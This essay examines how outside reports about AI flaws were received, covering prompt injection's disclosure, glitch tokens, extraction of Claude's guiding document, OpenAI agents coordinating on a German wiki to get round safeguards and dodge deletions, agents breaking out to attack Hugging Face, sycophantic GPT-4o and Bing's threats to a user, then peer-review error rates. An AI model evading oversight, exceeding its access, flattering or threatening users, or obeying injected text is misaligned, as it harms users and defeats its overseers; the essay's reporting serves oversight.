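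One reader mistakenly said that GPT-2 used a different table for its final step, and nostalgebraist replied with the line numbers in OpenAI's code where the model reuses the first table. Another reader pointed out that a paper about BERT, an earlier language model, had introduced essentially the same technique a few months before the post.

Alignment researchers were linking to the post by January 2021 and still were in July 2026. A teaching page from Bau Lab, a university research group, credits an "anonymous blog post" with the first attempt to interpret a GPT-like model this way.

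*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) later reported that the logit lens fails to produce plausible guesses for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Different layers can represent the same information differently, so a table made for the last layer may give wrong readings for the others. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, uses a separate learned translation for each layer.

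nostalgebraist had described this weakness in the original post. A model could rearrange its numbers at every layer without changing its answers, and the lens would then show nonsense. In May 2021 nostalgebraist also shared a variant that worked much better on some models. The 2023 paper therefore improved a method whose inventor had already explained how it could fail.

### Two discoveries of prompt injection

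Prompt injection can hijack even a simple translation program. If a program built on GPT-3 is given a sentence to translate that tells it to write "Haha pwned!!", the model may follow that instruction instead of translating it.

Hackaday (2022) compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which a website runs a visitor's input as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart. A language model receives its instructions and the text it should work on together, and can't reliably tell them apart. Adding a warning to ignore orders in the text didn't solve the problem.

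Preamble, an AI security startup, told OpenAI about prompt injection on May 3, 2022, according to emails reproduced in its paper *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and, on May 19, suggested ways to reduce the risk. The public learned about prompt injection that September, when Riley Goodside posted an example on Twitter.

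Preamble sells AI security and benefits from the credit, so its account isn't neutral. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, gives the same order of events, but Selvi may have relied on Preamble for the date. The emails are still good evidence that the private report came first. Nothing suggests that Goodside knew about that report.

Specialists responded within days of the public posts. On September 15, Twitter users got a GPT-3 bot run by Remoteli.io to repeat whatever they wanted, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 352*. Wikipedia credits the programmer Simon Willison with the name "prompt injection". Jon Cefalu of Preamble had called it "command injection". Cefalu announced the earlier report in a comment on a post by the security writer Schneier (2022), explaining that people were now using the attack in the wild.

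More than four months had passed since the first email. OpenAI may have used that time well, but Preamble's account doesn't mention any fix. A complete fix was probably impossible, since companies still pay for reports of prompt injection and run contests to find more. But people building products on GPT-3 could have been warned publicly and early, without a working example, to keep it away from private data and important decisions.

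The idea of prompt injection has also helped describe failures that don't involve an attacker. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed 27 cases in which an unreleased model had, in effect, written prompt injections for itself during training. The model put them in the summaries it wrote for its own later use on long tasks.

### Words that ChatGPT couldn't repeat

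Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins had spent two months developing a way to find prompts that lead a model to a chosen answer when they came across their best-known discovery. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* describes how they sorted GPT's tokens into clusters and looked for the token nearest the centre of each. They expected typical members of the clusters but kept getting the same few odd strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan".

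The researchers found little about the strings by searching the web, so they asked ChatGPT. When they asked it to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it wrote "distribute". An older GPT-3 model responded to some of the strings with evasions, religious remarks or insults. When they asked it to repeat "StreamerBot", it answered, "You're a jerk."

The pair then tested all 50,257 tokens on GPT-3, which left a few thousand suspect tokens. They gave these to ChatGPT in groups of 50, and 374 still caused problems. They classed 133 of the 374 as "truly weird" and the other 241 as "merely confused", because ChatGPT had only completed a fragment, such as turning "bsite" into "website".

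They suspected that OpenAI had used one collection of text to choose the tokens and a more carefully selected one to train the models. A string common in the first collection could therefore become a token that rarely appeared in the training text. Readers traced several of the strings to the usernames of people who counted upwards together on Reddit, one number per comment. Their usernames had appeared often enough to become tokens, but OpenAI had apparently left most of those comments out of the training text.

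Readers also corrected parts of the post. One argued that the odd position of these tokens in GPT-2 came from how that model reuses its table, so the pattern might not hold for GPT-3. Another pointed out that OpenAI's models sometimes gave varying answers to ordinary prompts too, even at settings that should have prevented it. The post had presented this as a peculiarity of the strange tokens. A third cited a 2019 paper that had already used a very similar method for finding prompts, which made this planned part of the research less original than the accidental discovery of the tokens.

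ChatGPT appeared to have been patched by February 14, 2023. The following year, Land and Bartolo confirmed in *Fishing for Magikarp* that many models have tokens that rarely or never appeared in the models' training data. They developed a systematic way to find these tokens by examining a model's vocabulary and weights, then testing likely candidates with prompts. Developers can now look for these tokens before releasing a model instead of waiting for someone to stumble on them.

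Rumbelow and Watkins were outsiders to OpenAI but not amateurs. MATS, a training programme, lists them as fellows. Their discovery is at least as good a reason to fund people to explore with a mentor's help as it is to read unsolicited mail.

### The document behind Claude's character

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, Richard Weiss asked it for its system message, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes Weiss's account. Weiss was used to Claude models making up parts of this message, but Opus 4.5 several times included a section called "soul_overview", which sounded unusually specific. Weiss regenerated the response ten times and got the same text, apart from one missing remark in brackets.

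A model that invents a long document will usually word it differently each time, so Weiss had good reason to think that Claude had memorised this one. Repetition alone couldn't prove it, because a model set to pick the most likely word at every step will also repeat its inventions. Repetition also couldn't show who had written the text or why, which only Anthropic could settle.

Weiss published the text on LessWrong, where Willison saw it but waited for confirmation before writing about it. On December 2 Willison reported that Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, had confirmed that the company trained Claude on a real document. Askell said that most of the extracted versions were faithful to it and that Anthropic intended to release the full text.

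The recovered document was about 14,000 tokens long and described how Anthropic wanted Claude to think and behave, such as by watching for prompt injection. Anthropic published a much longer version, called a constitution, on January 21, 2026. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new constitution* that the published version's acknowledgements list 15 external contributors, including two Catholic clergymen.

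Anthropic already planned to publish, so Weiss may have changed only the timing, by about seven weeks. The find was still useful to outsiders, because it is easier to show that a model has a flaw when its developer's intentions are public.

Weiss is probably the closest of the five to an amateur. Tangermann calls him an "AI tinkerer" in *Anthropic's "Soul Overview" for Claude Has Leaked*. But he had extracted system messages often enough to notice that this one was different. Someone asking Claude about its instructions for the first time could have seen the same section and assumed Claude had made it up.

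### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the web for signs of AI agents acting without permission. On DseWiki, a little-used German programming site that anyone can edit, they found more than 15,000 edits by agents that seemed to belong to OpenAI. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents had used the site as a message board in May and June, sharing ways to get round OpenAI's safeguards.

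The public evidence included pages that some agents had signed with names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and server logs that pointed to Microsoft's Azure service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Anyone can choose a username and many companies rent Azure servers, so neither clue would have been conclusive alone. But *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before Reuters reported it on September 4, and hadn't made it public.

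The wiki's volunteer moderators had started deleting the pages in June, two months before the researchers Von Arx and Byrd saw them. One agent noticed that the deletions were alphabetical and told the others to use a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". The moderators may have had no reason to treat the behaviour as more than spam.

Within hours of the find, volunteers, including an independent researcher in Germany, began identifying more sites (Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026). By September 9 the count had reached at least 12 (Nolan, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026). One of the sites was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents had made almost 30 edits.

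Kenneth DeGraff found that agents had also collected data from an FBI crime statistics site, using access keys that other people had left exposed online. The researchers explained that the agents had got round restrictions on bots and hadn't hacked a private FBI database. Their care not to exaggerate made their other claims easier to trust.

Specialists were discussing the report within three days. In *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that more capable agents would increasingly find ways to communicate with each other, which could help them develop goals of their own. Fortune (2026) reports that politicians reacted too, with a promise of congressional hearings if the Democrats won the House and a New York legislator asking whether the case proved the need for mandatory rules.

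On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six other incidents and announced a new framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. Pearl writes that the company wants to publish these reports sooner, even when it hasn't fully explained or corrected the behaviour. The wiki report probably added to the pressure, but OpenAI was also dealing with its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so it's unclear from the timing which led to the change.

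Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, and Byrd had moved into research from quantitative trading. Both were outsiders to OpenAI, but they knew what they were looking for. The moderators were much closer to amateurs, and the episode suggests that they lacked a reason to connect odd edits with AI safety and an obvious place to report them.

### A real decline with the wrong explanation

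Outsiders can observe something correctly and still be wrong about its cause. In spring 2026, many users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had been giving worse results for two months. Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 session files in which Claude had used tools 234,760 times. InfoQ (2026) reports that in her data, Claude had become more likely to edit code without researching it first, and its reasoning had become shallower.

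*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) summarises Anthropic's investigation, which found that the models were not at fault. Three faults in the software around them had caused real problems that looked to users like a worse model. In one case, Anthropic meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software clear it again on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive.

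Session files can show that an agent is reasoning less, but they may not show whether the model has changed or the software is discarding its work. Someone outside Anthropic could have tested this by giving the same tasks to the same model through a different program. If the results there had been as good as before, a change in the model would have been an unlikely cause.

Anthropic was investigating itself and had an interest in clearing its models, but it gave specific causes and admitted that its own tests had missed all three faults. Many employees did not use the public version of the software, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality caused by a change in instructions. The company promised to have more staff use the public version and to test changes to instructions more broadly.

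The popular explanation was wrong, but the complaints behind it were right and useful. A reviewer who dismissed Laurenzo's analysis because Anthropic hadn't changed the model would have missed three faults. Not all of her claims have been confirmed, but the symptoms she described closely match the ones Anthropic found.

### What the successful finders had in common

All five successes began with an observation. None was a theory of how to align AI, although such theories make up much of what forums receive. When the finders did offer explanations, readers often had to correct them, as with the jump in GPT-2's early layers. The observations held up better because other people could check them cheaply:

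| Find | Finders | First sent or posted to | How others could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, 2020 | A pseudonymous blogger | LessWrong | Run the code |
| Prompt injection, 2022 | A security startup, then a Twitter user | OpenAI, then Twitter | Try a harmless sentence |
| Glitch tokens, 2023 | Two fellows of a training programme | LessWrong | Ask a model to repeat a word |
| Claude's document, 2025 | An AI tinkerer | LessWrong | Repeat the request, then ask Anthropic |
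| Agents on a wiki, 2026 | A non-profit's head and a former trader | The public, through Reuters | Read the pages and server logs |

Only Preamble used a private reporting channel, and specialists started discussing prompt injection after the public posts. But some of the other finds had no obvious channel. The logit lens was a research method, and Weiss had found a document rather than a fault. LessWrong, where three of the five finds appeared, suited both because its readers included people who could test them and wanted to.

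Formal credentials seem to have mattered less than experience with the systems. Readers of *interpreting GPT* didn't know its author's name, but they could see that nostalgebraist understood how GPT-2 worked. Rumbelow and Watkins had the support of a training programme, and Preamble's founders were already running a security company. Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026) says the company's chief executive had been doing doctoral work on controlling AI-generated text to prevent phishing. A reviewer who asked for a check that anyone could repeat would probably have kept all five finds, whereas one who demanded a publication record might have turned away nostalgebraist and Weiss.

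In most of these cases, someone else already had the information or found it independently. A paper had described much the same method as the logit lens, Preamble and Goodside both found prompt injection, and Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the document and the wiki. The outsiders' main contribution was often to make the information public in a form others could use. That is valuable, especially when a company has kept an incident to itself, but it doesn't show that specialists would never have known.

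### The attempts nobody counted

These finds are well known because they succeeded, and nobody has counted how many other attempts outsiders made. Three of the finds appeared on LessWrong over about six years. If outsiders sent the site 5,000 pieces of research in that time and each took half an hour to review, reviewers would have spent about 833 hours for each of the three. With 50,000 submissions, they would have spent about 8,333 hours for each. Both figures overstate the time needed to find something worthwhile, because LessWrong published other useful work too. The true figure is unknown and could be far from both.

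The missing attempts also make it hard to learn from what the finders had in common. In all five cases, at least one finder had relevant technical experience. If 90% of the people who send in observations have such experience, five randomly chosen cases would all fit this pattern 59% of the time, and a reviewer could learn almost nothing from it. If only 20% do, all five would fit by chance about three times in 10,000, and experience would look like a very good sign. A reviewer would need to know the backgrounds of the people whose observations led nowhere.

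Private reports are missing for a different reason, which is that a company that receives a good one may fix the flaw without telling anyone. Preamble published its emails only after prompt injection had become news. Official channels may therefore work better than these five cases suggest. Companies could show whether they do by publishing how many outside reports they receive, how many they confirm and what they change as a result.

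## Warnings that were missed and how to measure misses

Outsiders usually learn that a company overlooked a warning only if the problem later makes the news and somebody looks for earlier complaints. An ignored report about Microsoft's Bing chatbot was discovered this way.

### The Bing complaints

On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called "Sidney". Microsoft was testing a chat feature there under the code name Sydney. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) identifies the user as Deepa Gupta. The chatbot had turned rude after she compared it to a robot named Sofia. When she warned that she might report it, it replied that nobody would listen to her or believe her.

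A customer service representative replied to the post, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" Another user wrote that the bot should be removed or completely fixed, according to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023). The AI critic Gary Marcus found another complaint, dated December 5, in the thread (*What did they know, and when did they know it?*).

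Microsoft opened the new Bing to testers worldwide in early February 2023, almost 11 weeks after Gupta's post. Within two weeks, users were publishing hostile and bizarre conversations with it, including one in which it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him. Microsoft's chief technology officer told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Gupta had already found the hostility outside the lab and described it on Microsoft's website.

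Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Microsoft's web services, tweeted on February 19 that the company had received "literally zero negative feedback of this type" in a year of testing. The next day Ben Schmidt, who worked at a data-mapping company, drew attention to the forum thread. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) suggests that Microsoft had been working on the problem all along, but the statement it quotes says only that early testing had helped to inform the new version. That doesn't establish that anyone on the Bing team had read the complaint. Fortune couldn't confirm that the chatbot's replies were genuine, but they closely resemble replies other people saw in February, and Gupta posted them before there was any publicity to imitate. Microsoft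 has since taken the forum down, but *20th February 2023* (Willison, 2023) links to an archived copy.

One angry post about a quarrel with a chatbot is weak evidence. A support agent who had never heard of Sydney could hardly have judged it and needed someone to forward it to. Testing long conversations might then have revealed the problem, because Microsoft later explained that very long chats could confuse the model, and it limited their length.

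### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

OpenAI received a warning before it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains with unusual candour why the company released the update despite the warning.

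Before each release, experienced OpenAI staff spend time talking to the new model. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process didn't include a test for it. Its other tests of behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave those results more weight than the unease of a few staff and released the update.

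The user trial was badly suited to detecting this fault. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial then judged the update partly by the same kind of rating, which won't reveal flattery if users reward it. Bing's first week had also looked good by this measure. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* gave an approval rate of 71%, and Bloomberg gave 77%.

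Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its measurements over its testers. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, is more sympathetic, pointing out that odd models are common during development, that it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with one, and that a company may have hundreds of other signals to consider. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about models that turned out to be fine, so it's hard to know how much weight their unease deserved.

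OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and spent the next two days monitoring usage and user feedback. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night the company changed ChatGPT's system prompt. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback contributed to the decision, but OpenAI doesn't report how many people complained or how much weight it gave their complaints relative to its internal data.

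The company promised to test for sycophancy and to block future releases over concerns it couldn't measure precisely, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them directly, which would let outsiders object before a release.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In 2026 OpenAI received much more specific warnings. Its AI agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises the company's own investigation. On June 27 a monitoring tool had alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. About a month earlier, another team had seen agents using the board and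 reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Months before the attack, two employees had also emailed top executives to say that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) is based partly on those messages. According to the passage quoted in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. The employees say the company added no further precautions.

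These warnings came from insiders, who had much better access to decision-makers than any amateur. But The New York Times also reports that OpenAI initially dismissed security flaws that independent researchers had found. The company says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reports. One outsider, Adam Uzonyi, describes a "triage failure" in the handling of a report that ChatGPT had exposed other users' private data (Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*). By this account, part of the difficulty was telling a real leak from data the model had made up. OpenAI later reopened the report, gave it top priority and paid $2,000.

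Each kind of failure needs a different remedy:

| What happened to the warning | Example | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody able to judge it read it | The Bing complaint | A route from support staff to the chatbot's developers |
| Someone read it and misjudged it | The alert on June 27 | A second opinion before the test continued |
| Someone understood it and overruled it | The employees' emails | A person with power to delay the release and no stake in its date |

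The ChatGPT case falls between misjudging a warning and overruling it. OpenAI knew the testers were uneasy and went ahead, but nobody had worked out what was bothering them.

### Why false rejections are hard to count

People know about these warnings because something went wrong later. If Microsoft had limited long conversations before the launch, nobody would have had a reason to look for Gupta's post. Preamble's early private report of prompt injection is public only because the company published its own emails. A rejected theory leaves even less of a trace, since its author may give up. The known warnings also look clearer in hindsight than they were, because nobody looks for the similar complaints that came to nothing.

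With enough effort, a receiver can find out what happened to the submissions it rejected. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected 1,264 papers in 2014. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, searched for them seven years later and found 680, of which 427 had appeared in other conferences or journals. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

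That doesn't mean all 427 were wrongly rejected. Authors may have improved their papers in the meantime, and citation counts measure attention more than quality. The search also depended on papers keeping similar titles and authors, so the same method couldn't trace an anonymous jailbreak report.

### How far qualified reviewers disagree

NeurIPS has also measured how much its decisions on a paper depend on which reviewers it gets. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The 2021 organizers repeated the experiment without telling the reviewers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

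| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Share on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Chance that a paper rejected by one would pass the other | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If the 2021 committees had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. They disagreed less often than that, but each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. On 24 papers, the reviewers within each committee were unanimous, but the two committees reached opposite decisions.

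After the 2021 conference, the organisers asked the people who had overseen the disputed papers what had happened. In 48% of responses, they said the paper was borderline. In 45%, they stood by their own committee, and in only 7% they thought the other committee had been right. But some disagreements arose because one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

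The NeurIPS papers were professional work, and each had at least three reviewers. Reviewers of unsolicited alignment theories would probably agree about most of the hopeless ones, so they might disagree less overall. But they have less evidence for judging the plausible ones than NeurIPS reviewers have, who can often check an experiment or a proof, so a single moderator's rejection of a plausible theory is weak evidence that the theory is bad.

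Agreement between reviewers wouldn't prove them right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would be perfectly consistent if both chose papers by the number of references, and that consistent errors can be worse than inconsistent ones because they always exclude the same kind of work.

Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, notes that these two experiments are the only direct measurements of how often a fresh set of reviewers would change a conference's decision. Huang, an independent researcher, used public scores to estimate a disagreement rate of 20–25% for ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, simulated the same conference as its submissions grew eightfold. In their model, the risk of rejection for a paper in the top tenth rose from 13% in 2023 to 25% in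 2027. They define a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers' opinions have in common, because nobody can observe true quality. That definition would include any prejudice that all the reviewers share.

### Samples, public logs and reply times

The most direct way to look for false rejections is to have a second reader review a random sample of rejected submissions. This reader shouldn't know the original decisions, so the sample should also include some accepted submissions.

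Re-reading a sample of rejects works poorly when good submissions are rare. In the earlier invented example of a one-minute screen, the 942 rejects included 2 good submissions. Re-reading 100 rejects at half an hour each would take 50 hours, more than all the original work, and would have an 80% chance of finding neither. Finding no good submissions in the sample would not be very reassuring either, because even if the rejects contained 25, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about 6% of the time.

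A smaller sample can still show that a screen is failing badly. Re-reading 40 rejected submissions takes 20 hours, and if a tenth of all rejects are good, there is a 98.5% chance that at least one of the 40 is good. A receiver could also sample more heavily from submissions that narrowly failed, though it would then learn little about good work that reviewers had dismissed at a glance.

A public log, such as LessWrong's, lets people other than the moderators do the re-reading. Volunteers who browse it for interesting posts can't estimate an error rate, because they don't read a representative selection. Someone could instead re-read a random sample and publish the results without taking up the moderators' time.

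Time to first reply is the easiest measure to collect, since software can calculate it, and it can expose reports that nobody has read. In June 2025 the security firm Pen Test Partners reported flaws in the train operator Eurostar's customer chatbot and got no response despite several follow-ups, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The chatbot had no connection to sensitive customer data, so the flaws were not urgent. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* says Pen Test Partners tracked down Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn after 26 days. Eurostar had apparently outsourced its reporting process at about the time of the first message and claimed to have "no record" of the warnings.

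A company has to include unanswered reports when it measures reply time. Otherwise, if it answers 60 of 100 reports within two days and never answers the other 40, its average will look excellent. It should also exclude automatic acknowledgements and replies from people who can't assess the report. Gupta, for example, got a reply, but not from anyone who could do something about Sydney.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

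Two people who review the same pile independently can estimate how many good items they both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose reviewer A marks 12 items as good, reviewer B marks 10, and 6 items are on both lists. B found half of A's 12. If B finds half of all good items, then B's 10 are half of the total, which must be about 20:

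estimated total = A's items × B's items ÷ items on both lists = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different items, so they probably missed about 4.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. An overlap of 5 would raise it to 24, and an overlap of 8 would lower it to 15.

The calculation assumes that B is just as likely to find a good item that A missed as one that A found. Shared prejudices break this assumption and make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 30 good items, but 10 come from amateurs with odd writing styles, and both reviewers reject such work on sight. If the reviewers mark 12 and 10 of the other 20, with 6 in common, they will estimate that they missed 4 items when they missed 14. Milder prejudices also lower the estimate, because reviewers who favour the same conventional work produce lists that overlap more.

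Some professional reviewers are prejudiced against authors from low-status institutions. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes a 1982 study that resubmitted 12 published articles to the psychology journals that had printed them, replacing the authors' prestigious affiliations with invented, low-status ones. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. The journals rejected eight of the nine articles that went through review again, mostly citing serious flaws in their methods. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, each would have rejected about half of those the other accepted. Some of the eight rejections may therefore have been chance, but eight out of nine is much more than half.

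Hiding names and choosing reviewers with different backgrounds should make the reviewers' mistakes less similar, but using one LLM twice would make them more similar. *APRES* (2026) found that LLM-based reviews of papers can be much more consistent than human ones, and that a given model's decisions are very stable. Two runs of the same model would therefore produce nearly the same list, and the estimated number of misses would be close to zero regardless of what the model had overlooked.

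Careless marking instead makes the estimate too high. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one committee flagged 23 papers for possible ethical problems and the other flagged 22, with only 3 in common. The formula gives a total of about 169, of which the committees had found 42. But Beygelzimer and colleagues say reviewers were unsure which papers to flag, which means many of the flags may have been mistakes. Someone should check the marked items before using them in the calculation.

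### Who publishes these figures, and whether they are worth the time

No AI laboratory, forum or bug bounty appears to publish an estimate of how many good submissions it rejects. Anthropic came closest when it calculated how often rerunning its automated grader would have changed an outcome in its 2025 jailbreak challenge. That measured the grader's consistency, so it couldn't reveal mistakes the grader made every time. LessWrong and curl publish rejected material but no error rate. NeurIPS is experimenting on its reviewers again, but its *AI reviewing experiment* tests how LLM help affects reviews, not how often committees disagree.

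Reviewers have a reasonable excuse for not auditing rejections, because audits take time from better uses. In a discussion of one rejected comment under *[New] Rejected Content Section*, a LessWrong moderator said that working out exactly what it was "isn't really worth it" when the team was busy. Another said that once they have enough reason to reject something, they don't give it much more thought. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment increased the conference's reviewing work by about 10%. Arbuzov and colleagues calculate that giving each 2027 ICLR paper as many reviews as papers got in 2026 would take about 50 more working years. In their simulation, this would raise the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance only from 58.5% to 60.8%.

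The argument against rechecking rejects is strongest when new submissions are waiting, because reading those is a better use of the reviewer's time. In the screening example, finding a good submission among the rejects took about 40 times as long as finding one among new arrivals.

But that comparison holds only if the screen rejects few good submissions, and a receiver who has never checked can't know whether it does. Re-reading 40 rejects once a year would take 20 hours and probably expose a serious failure. If the sample contains nothing good, the receiver can go back to reading new submissions. An annual sample is too slow for reports of flaws that could get someone killed, so a second person should read each of those reports before anyone rejects it.
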